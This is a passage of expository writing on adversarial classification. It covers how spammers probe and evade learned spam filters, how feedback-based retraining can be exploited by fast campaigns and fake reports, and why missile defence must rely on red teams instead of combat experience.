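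Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take repeated turns. In the version with added words, the two never settled into a stable pair of strategies. When the spammer added one set of innocent words, the filter stopped treating them as innocent, and the spammer switched to another set. The first set then stopped appearing in spam, so the filter treated it as innocent again and the spammer could reuse it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. In every round the adversary-aware filter still did better than an ordinary one, which suggests that predicting the opponent's next move is useful even if the strategies never stabilize.

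Lowd and Meek found efficient ways for a spammer to reconstruct a filter without knowing its word ratios, provided the filter adds up a weight for each feature. They tried these methods on real spam data. A spammer can find innocent words simply by taking a message that the filter only just blocks, adding one word and sending it to his own account. If the message arrives, the filter counts that word as innocent. Checking 1,000 words takes about 1,000 test messages, which is very few for a spammer. He can then add the best words to everything he sends.

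### Systems that learn from attacks, and systems that may face only one

Email services retrain their filters using reports from people who mark a message as spam or move one out of the junk folder. This works well because readers usually recognise spam at once, so the service learns about many of its misses within hours. It learns less about false alarms, because people seldom look through the junk folder. A service can correct for this by having people label a random sample of all mail.

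Spammers can exploit the delay. If the filter adapts after one hour, it blocks 90% of the messages in a ten-hour campaign. But if the spammer sends them all within half an hour, the update comes too late to stop any of them.

Spammers can also attack the reports. Suppose a message reaches 100,000 people and one in 500 reports it, giving 200 reports. A spammer with 1,000 accounts can outvote them by marking the message as legitimate. The service then has to decide which accounts to trust, for example by how often their earlier reports proved correct. This is another discriminator that spammers can try to fool, so retraining needs its own threat model.

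Even with these problems, quick feedback limits the damage. If spammers find a completely successful trick once a month and engineers need a day to stop it, the filter fails about 3% of the time. A missile defence with the same failure rate would not protect a city, because the attacker would wait until he had a trick that worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists noted that armies learn more about some expensive weapons in training and combat, but a national missile defence offers almost no such experience.

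Its developers therefore have to rely on a red team for experience of being attacked. Building and inspecting countermeasures on the ground can't replace flight tests, but it can show which ones are worth flying, and it costs far less. The $100 million that the Pentagon spent on the first intercept test of the national system would have funded CHOP at its 1999 budget for 22 years.
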